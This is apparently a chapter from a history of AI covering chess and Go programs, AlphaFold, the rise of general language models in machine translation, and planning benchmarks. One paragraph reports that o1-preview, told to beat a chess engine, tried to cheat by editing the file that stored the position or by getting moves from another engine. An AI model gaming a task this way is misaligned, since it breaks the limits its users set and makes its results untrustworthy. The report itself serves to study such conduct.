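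Researchers at Google DeepMind took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The 15 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The researchers then trained a Transformer, the kind of network introduced for translation in 2017, to reproduce the estimates. The program uses the network to rate each legal move and plays the one with the highest rating, without examining the opponent's replies.

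The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only about 1% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. It did less well against other programs. The ratings below come from a tournament between programs and cannot be compared with human players' ratings.

| Program | Without search | With search |
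|---|---|---|
| The team's Transformer | 2299 | not applicable |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | not applicable | 2711 |

For AlphaZero and Leela, the first column shows the better of two ways of using the network alone. Even a modest search of 400 simulations added well over 400 points to each, so search remained very valuable.

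The Transformer also had a weakness in won positions. If one move forced checkmate in three and another in five, both had a winning chance of 100%, so the program did not favor the faster one. On its next turn it might switch to a different winning line, and sometimes this continued until the game was drawn. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all looked almost certain to win, which meant that their program did use search at the very end of some games. All of the network's skill also came from Stockfish's searches, so it depended on planning done beforehand. Still, an observer who saw only the moves would have had trouble telling that the program was not looking ahead.

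### Look-ahead inside a network

A program without an explicit search may still look ahead within its network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela's policy network, which rates moves in a single pass. The network is a Transformer with a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square.

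The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

To test this, the team ran the network twice on each puzzle, once on the original board and once on a slightly altered one, for instance with a piece missing. They then copied the values for one square from the second run into the first. Copying the values for the square of White's second move, h4 in the example, reduced the network's confidence in the right first move by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, had an average effect equivalent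 to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

They also found a part of the attention mechanism that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting one number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. In positions where Leela found one clearly best line, a simple program used some of the network's internal values to predict White's second move correctly 92% of the time.

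These results are strong evidence that the network sometimes works out a later move before choosing the first. They don't show how often it does this, because the team chose puzzles that were likely to require it. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play, but that this varied greatly with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), other learned habits can override the network's look-ahead, so it may represent the right continuation and still play a different move.

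These findings weaken the distinction between programs that search and programs that only map an input to an output. Nobody designed Leela's network to look ahead, but training on chess produced some look-ahead. A system's design is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it plans. Researchers later asked whether language models plan, but they know much less about what to look for there.

### How amateurs' tricks beat superhuman Go programs

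By 2022 the best Go programs were far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It learned much as AlphaZero had, but it always played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult that copy's network to predict its replies.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The team then changed KataGo to prevent this kind of loss and trained a second attacker. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and fail to detect that the ring was about to be captured. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Both attackers were poor players that lost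 to human amateurs.

More search helped KataGo somewhat, but it still lost 72% of the games when it examined 10 million positions per move. Its search used an exact world model but relied on the network to evaluate the positions it reached, and the network misjudged positions with these rings. Strong players rarely create them, so KataGo's self-play training probably included very few.

Other strong Go programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help. KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the new versions by retraining the attacker against each one. The attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The May 2024 version, which had been trained further, lost 56% of its games even when it used 65,536 simulations per move. The added training made the attack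 less reliable, but KataGo still lost most of its games to the retrained attacker, so it hadn't learned the general principle.

Most opponents will never play this way, and the attackers needed a great deal of practice against a program that could not adapt. KataGo remains superhuman in ordinary games. But its skill does not extend to every position the rules allow, so even within one game, a program's average performance can be a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar positions.

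### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

DeepMind's other famous narrow system, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins instead of choosing moves. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2021 researchers had determined the shapes of about 100,000 proteins but knew the amino acid sequences of billions. Simulating the physics of folding was too slow and inaccurate to predict the shapes of even moderately sized proteins.

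AlphaFold 2 uses evidence from evolution instead. Given a protein's amino acid sequence, it first searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences so that corresponding amino acids are in the same column. Suppose position 48 has a negative charge wherever position 12 has a positive one, and in some species the charges are reversed. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, so a change in one would disrupt the structure without a matching change in the other. Many such pairs give a rough map of which parts lie close together. If researchers have already measured the structure of a related protein, the program can use that too.

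In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) call the next stage the Evoformer. It has 48 blocks of attention and related layers and works on two tables. One has a row for each related protein and a column for each position in the chain, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions. Information passes both ways between the tables, so evidence from the sequences changes the estimated relation between two positions, and that estimate affects how the network processes the sequences.

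The distances for different pairs of positions also have to be consistent. If position 1 is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from position 2, and position 2 is 6 from position 3, then positions 1 and 3 can't be more than 11 apart. Some layers therefore update each pair using the other two sides of a triangle. The designers arranged the layers so that the network could easily learn such constraints, but they did not program the inequality as a rule.

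Finally, the structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, places all the pieces at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. It allows breaks in the chain at this stage so that it can correct one part without moving the rest. The program feeds its result back through the network several times to refine it. It also estimates how accurate each part of the prediction is, which helps biologists decide how far to trust it.

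DeepMind trained the network on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It then used the network to predict about 350,000 more structures, and trained a new network on a mixture of the predicted and measured ones.

### CASP14 and the limits of AlphaFold 2

Since 1994 a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested such programs every two years. Organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have found but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation. After aligning the prediction with the measured structure, one takes the distance d between each predicted position and the true one, and calculates

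√(Σd² / n)

where n is the number of positions. In the fourteenth round, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 Å for the backbone of the chain, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of positions. The next best group's was 2.8 Å. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. When all atoms counted, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

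AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's finished structure, but not how the chain folds into it. It generally gives the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, although many proteins change shape as they work. It can leave a correctly formed space for a zinc ion without predicting the ion. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped considerably when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that predictions were much weaker for proteins whose shape depended mainly on contact with other proteins. They described the network as searching through arrangements for difficult proteins before settling on one, but it did this by repeatedly correcting a single answer, not by predicting the effects of actions.

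### AlphaFold 3 and the 2026 contest

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also models DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* lists several programs with similar abilities, including RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which came out a few months before AlphaFold 3, and the later Boltz and Chai families. By 2026 the software company Tamarind Bio also offered the newer OpenFold3 and ESMFold2 in its *Structure Prediction* menu.

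AlphaFold 3 brought only small gains for proteins themselves. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found it slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on complexes, which are groups of molecules bound together. The difference disappeared when researchers had AlphaFold 2 generate very many candidate structures and chose among them.

By the 2024 contest, single proteins had become fairly easy to predict. According to the *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, the entrants could predict every target's overall fold. But the *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classed more than 30% of the complexes as very hard, especially antibodies bound to their antigens, and each group got only about a quarter of these right. An antibody and a virus have not spent long evolving to fit each other, so related sequences provide much less evidence of how they bind.

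The organisers saw signs of a plateau. They said on CASP's page for its 2026 round that they would concentrate on problems where deep learning "has yet to deliver", including immune complexes, RNA and proteins with several shapes. The results came out in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their structures. A first place does not show how many of the hard targets a team got right, but combining existing programs looks more like steady improvement than another leap such as that of 2020.

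General AI agents have begun to attempt protein structure prediction. In December 2026, Zheng, Chen and colleagues reported in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that agents built for writing software could predict structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but did much worse without them. The agents were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

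### Why these tasks suited learning

Chess and protein folding have little in common as problems, but the conditions for learning them were similar.

| System | Fixed goal | Source of correction | Supply of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | Win the game | The rules settle every result | 44 million games against itself |
| MuZero, Atari | Score points | The game keeps the score | Up to 20 billion frames per game |
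| AlphaFold 2 | Place the atoms correctly | Measured structures | About 100,000 proteins with known structures, and over 2 billion sequences |

In each case the goal stayed the same throughout training, and a computer could calculate how far an attempt had fallen short. Failed attempts also did little damage: a lost game of chess used a few seconds of one chip's time, and a wrong protein structure harmed nobody. Training on proteins was possible only because laboratories had already paid to measure their structures. AlphaFold 2 could train on those measurements repeatedly but could not have produced them. Translation also had plenty of data but lacked an exact score, which is partly why the 2018 claim of human parity was so hard to settle.

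The systems did worst where these conditions were weakest. AlphaFold 2 struggled with proteins that had few known relatives, and KataGo struggled with positions that rarely came up in its practice games. Bigger networks and more computing power helped the programs make better use of their practice, but did not provide the kinds of practice they lacked.

The traveller from Trento has no exact score for a good holiday, since he or she has to weigh cost against comfort and may change his or her mind on the way. Nobody can repeat the real trip a million times to learn how to avoid missing the last connection out of Sydney. A program could practise in a simulator, but only on the mishaps its builders had thought of.

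## 2019 to 2026: general language models at the specialists' tasks

The translation systems, game players and protein predictors of the 2010s all had to be trained on their own task. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could translate, though badly, after being trained only to predict the next word in about eight million web documents.

OpenAI's researchers prompted GPT-2 to translate by giving it several lines of the form "English sentence = French sentence", then a new English sentence and an equals sign. The most likely continuation of such a list is the French translation of the last sentence. GPT-2's BLEU score from English to French was 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. From French to English it scored 11.5, while the best method at the time that learned without paired sentences scored 33.5. Even this performance surprised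 OpenAI, because it had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training text. About 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40 gigabytes of text, including phrases quoted and explained on English pages.

GPT-3 followed in 2020, with over a hundred times as many adjustable settings. About 7% of the words in its training text were not English. Given 64 example translations, it scored 39.2 from French to English, above the 35.0 of the best specially trained system that OpenAI could find, though OpenAI suspected that better ones existed. It scored only 32.6 from English to French, against 45.6 for the best specialist, probably because it had been trained on far more English. The examples indicated what sort of text should come next but did not change the network.

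In 2023 Google researchers looked for the source of this ability in the training text of PaLM, a larger model, and found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences in at least 44 languages, which nobody had included on purpose. Smaller models trained without the bilingual text translated much worse, but the effect shrank as model size increased. Larger models apparently learned more from text in a single language. Such text also contains knowledge of the world that helps with translation. Parliamentary proceedings rarely mention playpens, but the web mentions them often, and a model trained on much of it can use that knowledge to translate Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen.

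GPT-3 still needed a carefully written prompt to translate. Given only an English sentence, it might continue the text in English. From about 2022, developers trained models further on requests paired with good answers, then rewarded the kinds of answer that people preferred. Users could then just write "translate this into Italian", and could add that the tone should be formal or that a product's name must stay in English.

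### Overtaking the specialists

The 2023 report on WMT, a yearly comparison of machine translation systems, had the subtitle "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet" (LLMs are large language models). In the next report, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) wrote that the era of LLMs had arrived but that machine translation was "Not Solved Yet". The best system overall that year was a general model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

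Human translators were also losing their lead. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tracked how human translations ranked in the WMT campaigns where annotators had classified each error. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, none ranked first in any of the three pairs, and the four human translations came 2nd, 6th, 8th and 9th. Annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair and year.

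Good systems were making so few mistakes that the organisers needed harder texts, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. For news, speech and social media posts, they used a neural network to predict, from the original alone, how well each paragraph of a candidate document would be translated. They kept the documents with the worst average predictions and threw out any that were garbled. For English news they collected only opinion pieces, whose style is more complex than ordinary reporting, and for fiction they used two chapters of an amateur story published in April 2025. All the texts were originals in the source language, which avoided one of the faults in the 2018 claim of human parity.

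For most languages, professional annotators read the translations in the context of the whole document. They marked each error as minor or major and gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. The organisers then grouped systems whose scores were too close to separate statistically. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 language pairs, while the human translations were in the top group for only six of 15. The organisers had picked texts that they expected to be hard for machines, which should if anything have favoured the human translators.

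General models also beat the dedicated services. Dranch (2025), a co-author of the report, notes in the slides *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task. But specialist systems were by then less distinct from general models, since most of the 36 entries from participants used language models, often ones that the team had trained further for translation.

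### Why automatic scores picked the wrong winner

One of these entries was Shy-hunyuan-MT, from the Chinese company Tencent. It ranked first on automatic scores in every language pair but one. The human judges placed it well below the top systems, although it was still the best of the smaller, openly available models.

The scores came largely from successors to BLEU, many of them neural networks trained on past human ratings to predict new ones. A translation system can produce many versions of a passage and keep the one with the highest predicted rating. Some of the resulting gain reflects better translation, but the rest comes from versions that the predictor overrates, and a ranking that relies on similar predictors will count these as improvements too. The organisers had cautioned in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that it might favour systems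 that choose among their outputs this way.

These predictors are also weak at choosing between good translations, which is the comparison that now matters. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether various methods could find the translation that people had rated highest among eight translations of each passage from the 2025 contest. Guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time. For Chinese, the older predictor that agreed best with people overall succeeded 14.1% of the time. GPT-5.4, a general model that reasoned about the translations and compared them two at a time, succeeded 22.2% of the time for Chinese and about 36% for Russian. General models had become the better judges as well as the better translators, but they still disagreed with people most of the time about which translation was best.

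Human judges also disagree about translation quality. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for a single translation typically varied by about 16 points. A contest therefore needs many judgements before a difference of two or three points is meaningful.

### The human scores of 2026

For 2026 the organisers dropped the automatic ranking and had people judge every entry except obviously broken ones. According to WMT (2026), they also attached instructions to the texts, such as a required level of formality or a file format to preserve, and counted a failure to follow them as an error. In this "contrastive" evaluation, each annotator judged several translations of a passage at once. Annotators saw a system's translations less often the weaker it looked, which left more time to compare systems of similar quality.

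*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the results for 16 of the 23 language pairs from the published human scores. Translations that people had written from scratch came first. Machine translations that people had corrected came eighth when scores were averaged over passages and second when they were averaged over documents. The corrected translations did well on speech, which has much less weight in the average over passages because a speech transcript supplied only one passage and a software document could supply up to 37.

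Human translators seem to have regained first place, but their lead is small and the evidence for it is limited. Fresh human translations existed for only three of the 16 language pairs: Czech to German, English to Icelandic and English to Estonian. The lead can be estimated by comparing both humans and machines with PseudoRef, Kanojia and colleagues' own entry. PseudoRef scored 5.7 points less than the fresh human translations on the passages they shared, and about 3.7 points less than the average of six of the strongest systems in the same three language pairs. People were therefore ahead of those systems by roughly two points out of 100. The organisers had also given translators a revised brief that year, which may have improved the human translations.

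PseudoRef incidentally provides a good comparison of general and specialised models. For each document, it chose from up to 26 machine translations by seven models, mainly by predicted rating. Human judges gave the chosen translations an average score of 81.4 when they came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 65.2 when they came from a smaller open model, usually one built for translation. Gemini's own entry scored about 82.5 on the passages where a smaller model's version was chosen, so harder documents do not explain the lower average. The predictor had rated TranslateGemma, a specialised model from Google, above both large general models.

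An early version of the selection method chose 145 documents in the wrong language. Of the 198 translations it selected for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The predictors scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh, so Kanojia and colleagues had to add a separate language check.

Another automatic ranking of the 2026 entries reversed the order of the two kinds of human translation. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, had a small general model list the errors in every entry. Corrected machine output ranked first, and translation from scratch ranked in the middle. They suggested that such a model may mark fewer errors in text that stays close to the structure of the original, which would lower the scores of translators who take liberties that human readers like.

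The overall comparison between human and machine translation depends on what is measured. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine systems now surpass the human translation in accuracy, though different scoring methods ranked the systems inconsistently. In 2018, accuracy over whole articles was one of human translators' clearest advantages.

### Where translation is still weak

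The quality of the best translations depends heavily on the text. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had people check one strong system on the 2024 and 2026 test texts in nine widely spoken languages. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one major error in 15.8% of the 2024 passages and 24.0% of the 2026 ones. The annotators and some details of the method changed between the two checks, so the comparison is approximate. But at either rate, a translated contract or medical leaflet still needs a careful reader.

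Speech was the hardest material to translate in 2025, probably because most systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. It was still hard in 2026, when human judges gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 88.6 on plain documents and 74.7 on those that came with a video or screenshot. The judges watched the video, so a system lost points even if it translated a faulty transcript perfectly.

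Methods that learn from examples used to be clearly weak at translating languages with little written text. The gap has narrowed quickly, at least by automatic scores. The figures below are from *Hy-MT3*, which describes Tencent's latest specialised translator. Two language models scored each output from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human translation.

| System | WMT 2026 texts | 64 less common languages, to and from English | Mandarin to and from Tibetan, Uyghur and three others |
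|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 | 95.1 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 | 94.1 | 86.9 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | 85.6 | 92.7 | 83.9 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 | 79.4 | 55.8 |

Unlike Hy-MT3, the three general models reasoned before answering, which gave them an advantage but cost much more. The last column is the least certain. A second automatic method gave GPT-6.1 only 71.8 there, and Hy-MT3 70.2. The first column also leaves out the three smallest languages in the 2026 contest, Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi. Still, Tencent's previous model had scored 67.8 on the less common languages, so much of that model's weakness there came from too little training, which Tencent was able to correct.

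General models now mostly translate terminology correctly when given the right terms. Cohere gave systems a glossary with each text and counted how often they used the prescribed translation. Several general models did so about 90% of the time, compared with 48% for DeepL and 38% for Google Translate. This is the clearest benefit of a model that can follow instructions. Finding the terms is harder than using them, as the WMT organisers concluded in the title of their 2026 report on terminology, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

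Long documents gave the opposite result. Cohere joined two texts into one of about 9,900 words and asked for a translation into nine languages in a single request. DeepL had the highest automatic score, 56.5, followed by Cohere's new translation model with 48.9. Most general models scored around 20. The test used only one text and compared each translation piece by piece with a human version, so a model that merged or dropped paragraphs probably lost many points. DeepL may also have cut the text into parts before translating. An ordinary program can do that for any model, but names may then be translated inconsistently, a problem that spoiled Microsoft's translations in 2018.

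### Language models at chess

General models learned some chess by accident, as they had learned translation. The web contains millions of games written as lists of moves, and models trained to predict text learn to continue them. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that one version of GPT-3.5 played at a rating of about 1750, the level of a good club player, when given the moves so far in standard notation. It attempted an illegal move in 16% of games. Some later models trained for conversation played worse.

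In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight general models, which had no access to chess engines. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4 to 0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated o3's rating at about 1200 and Grok 4's at about 800, which are typical of beginners or casual players. Another entrant, Kimi K2, lost its match because it could not find legal moves within the permitted number of attempts. These results show how uneven a general model's abilities can be, since the same companies' models were beating human translators at WMT at the time. They do not show the limit of what general models can do, because the strongest models of December 2026 are more than a year newer.

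Google DeepMind's grandmaster-level program without search was also a Transformer, so the kind of network is not the obstacle. But that program received the current position as input and was trained on Stockfish's evaluations. A general model usually gets a list of moves and has to work out where the pieces are, and most of the games in its training data were played by people who made mistakes. Stockfish updates the board exactly, millions of times a second. A general model that reasons in words about what might happen next has to update the board correctly after every imagined move, and a single error makes the rest of the line worthless.

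A model that can run other programs can play well more easily by using the chess engine Stockfish. To do so, it has to recognise that it faces a chess problem, pass on the position correctly and report the answer. In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave several models access to a computer and told them to win against a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview often tried to cheat, for instance by editing the file that stored the position or by getting moves from another copy of an engine.

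### Language models and protein structure

With proteins, general models mostly rely on the specialised programs. One example is the Virtual Lab, which researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described in 2024. Several copies of GPT-4o, assigned roles such as immunologist and computer scientist, discussed in writing how to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. They chose four existing nanobodies to modify and wrote code to run three tools in sequence. A protein language model suggested mutations, a version of AlphaFold predicted how each candidate would bind to the virus, and the physics program Rosetta estimated the binding strength. The researchers made 92 of the designs in the laboratory, and two bound better to recent variants than the originals did.

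GPT-4o did not predict any of those structures, and the coding agents in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that did attempt predictions relied heavily on databases. For many proteins, an agent can look up AlphaFold's prediction instead of making its own, because DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

### Why general models took over only one of the three tasks

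The three tasks differ in how much of the useful data is in text. Translation uses text, which general models learn from anyway, and almost everything they learn about the world helps. Text about proteins rarely gives the positions of atoms. That information is in archives of measurements, and AlphaFold's network has special parts for turning it into shapes. Chess is in between, because text contains plenty of games, but a program can produce better ones by playing against itself.

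Search also helps much less in translation than in chess. The University of Amsterdam's 2026 entry had general models revise each document seven times and then compared the versions. It was among the stronger systems, but human judges rated a single attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro about as highly. A chess engine can look ahead efficiently because the rules are exact, whereas a language model has to write out each line of play.

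The remaining consideration is price, and Tencent's largest specialised translator is cheaper to run because it uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token. It scores within a few points of GPT-6.1, so a company with millions of product descriptions to translate may well prefer it. Someone with one difficult letter will pay a little more for a general model that can also explain a doubtful phrase. Chess has no such trade-off, because Stockfish is free, runs on a phone and is stronger than any person. Training a general model to match it would be expensive and bring very little benefit.

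General models have taken over part of the work of using the specialised programs. In the Virtual Lab, they chose which tools to use and in what order, which a biologist would normally do. People still set the goal, commented on the plans and did the laboratory work.

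## 2022 to 2026: whether language models can plan from a written description

The Virtual Lab's sequence of tools was a kind of plan, but such plans are hard to mark because nobody can list every sequence that would have worked. Plans for problems written in PDDL, the formal language of the planning competitions, are much easier to mark because a simple program can follow them step by step and find the first mistake. Researchers can give the same problems to a language model and to a classical planner such as LAMA, and count the valid plans each produces.

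For several years language models solved so few planning problems that many planning researchers concluded the models could not plan at all. By 2026 the best models were solving about as many competition problems as the best planning programs.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, led the most influential early tests. In 2022 his group released PlanBench, a collection of planning problems for language models. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, the domain of the Sussman anomaly. In PlanBench's version, a robot hand picks up a block and puts it down in separate actions, so the three-move solution to the anomaly takes six actions.

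GPT-4, the strongest model of early 2023, solved about a third of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems and averaged a success rate of about 12% across the group's domains. The group then replaced the names of the actions and facts with unrelated words and called the result Mystery Blocksworld. The solution to the Sussman anomaly looks like this in the two versions.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
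|---|---|
| Take C off A | Feast C from A |
| Put C on the table | Succumb C |
| Pick up B | Attack B |
| Put B on C | Overcome B from C |
| Pick up A | Attack A |
| Put A on B | Overcome A from B |

The description still gives every precondition and effect. To "attack" an object, for example, three facts called "province", "planet" and "harmony" must hold, and afterwards "pain" holds instead. A classical planner solves both versions the same way because it never uses the meaning of the words. GPT-4's success rate fell below 5%. Mystery Blocksworld is still in use. *AlgoPilot* (2026) includes it because a model cannot recognise the domain directly and has to work out what the actions do.

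### The retrieval argument

Kambhampati's explanation, quoted in PPC Land's *large language models lack true reasoning capabilities researchers argue*, is that language models excel at "universal approximate retrieval" and do not reason from principles. Like IBM's 1990 language model, they learn by predicting text, though they are far more sophisticated. The web is full of recipes, itineraries, manuals and worked exercises, so a model can produce something that looks like a plan for almost anything. But nothing in this process ensures that each step's preconditions will hold when the plan reaches it.

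He also argued that a language model that answers immediately cannot be doing the same kind of search as a planner. The model does about the same amount of work for each word, however hard the problem is, while a planner may need vastly more time for a hard problem than for an easy one. Mystery Blocksworld then served as a test of whether models were retrieving or planning, since only retrieval should depend on familiar words.

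The argument helps explain why so many people thought the models could plan. Someone in Trento who asks for a plan to reach Canberra will get sensible advice about trains, flights and visas. The traveller fills in missing steps and notices when a connection is too short, but may credit the model with the result. In Blocksworld nobody makes these repairs, so one impossible step invalidates the plan.

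GPT-4's collapse shows that it depended heavily on the names, but not that it was only retrieving when the names were familiar. A system could plan and still need familiar words to understand the problem. The argument from computing time was stronger, but it applied only to models that answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning first can do more work on a harder problem.

### Pairing a model with a checker

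Kambhampati and colleagues thought language models could still be useful for planning. They proposed LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests a plan and an external program checks it. If the checker finds an error, it describes the error to the model, which then tries again. Any plan that passes is valid, however unreliable the model is, but the model may never suggest a valid plan.

With up to 15 rounds of such feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of a sample of Blocksworld problems. It solved only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld, so accurate feedback helped little when the model could hardly interpret the problem.

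Kambhampati's group found that asking a model to criticize its own plans made them worse and that using sound external checkers made them better, according to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026). This fits the retrieval argument, since a model that only imitates plans would probably only imitate criticism too.

### What o1 changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Kambhampati's group tested it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), which called earlier progress on PlanBench "surprisingly slow". o1-preview solved about 98% of the Blocksworld problems and 53% of the Mystery Blocksworld ones.

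On larger Blocksworld problems, which needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview's success rate dropped to about 24%. It recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems and usually offered a plan for the rest. Running it on a hundred problems cost about $42, while a classical planner solved all of them at almost no cost. *SokoBench* (2026), by Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, reports that in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, o1-preview solved about 10 to 12% of problems alone and about 43% in an LLM-Modulo arrangement.

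The results for o1 were already hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot plan by themselves. Kambhampati's group said, correctly, that o1 was a different kind of system from the models they had criticised. They also pointed out that it was expensive and did not guarantee correct plans.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The dispute became much more public in June 2025, when Apple researchers published "The Illusion of Thinking". They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step: the Tower of Hanoi, a river crossing, a game of jumping checkers and a version of Blocksworld. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model failed completely. As the puzzles approached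 that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more.

Many readers took this as proof that the models did not really reason. Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, soon posted a reply that listed Claude as a co-author. The reply began partly as a joke and contained errors, but its two main objections are easy to check.

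One objection was that some answers were too long for the models to write. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. At about ten tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per move, the answer needs more than 300,000 tokens, and the models could write only about 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they wrote it correctly.

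The other objection concerned the river-crossing puzzle. Apple had included cases that have no solution and counted every one as a failure by the model. In the puzzle, several actors, each with an agent, have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

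Neither objection explains all the failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models were already making mistakes with about eight discs, where the solution takes only 255 moves and fits easily within the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. Researchers at Spain's national research council repeated parts of the study in July 2025. They found that models could solve very large river crossings if a solution existed, but still had trouble with about eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi.

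The Tower of Hanoi has a short recipe that works for any number of discs, so a long solution mainly tests whether a system can follow a recipe hundreds of times without slipping. Apple found that including the recipe in the question did not help, which suggests that carrying out the moves was the harder part. If a model makes an error with probability p at each step, its chance of completing ℓ steps is

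(1 − p)^ℓ

If errors are independent, a model that gets 1% of steps wrong has a 78% chance of completing 25 steps without an error and a 37% chance of completing 100. It may therefore use the correct method for solving the puzzle and still fail most of the long versions.

*SokoBench* reduces Sokoban to a corridor with one player, one box and one goal, so the player only has to keep moving in the same direction. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss 120B became unreliable when the solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues interpret this as a limit on planning ahead, but they also suggest that the models miscounted the squares, and there is little else in the task to get wrong. Giving the models a classical planner helped only modestly, probably because they still had to describe the corridor to it correctly.

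### 360 new problems

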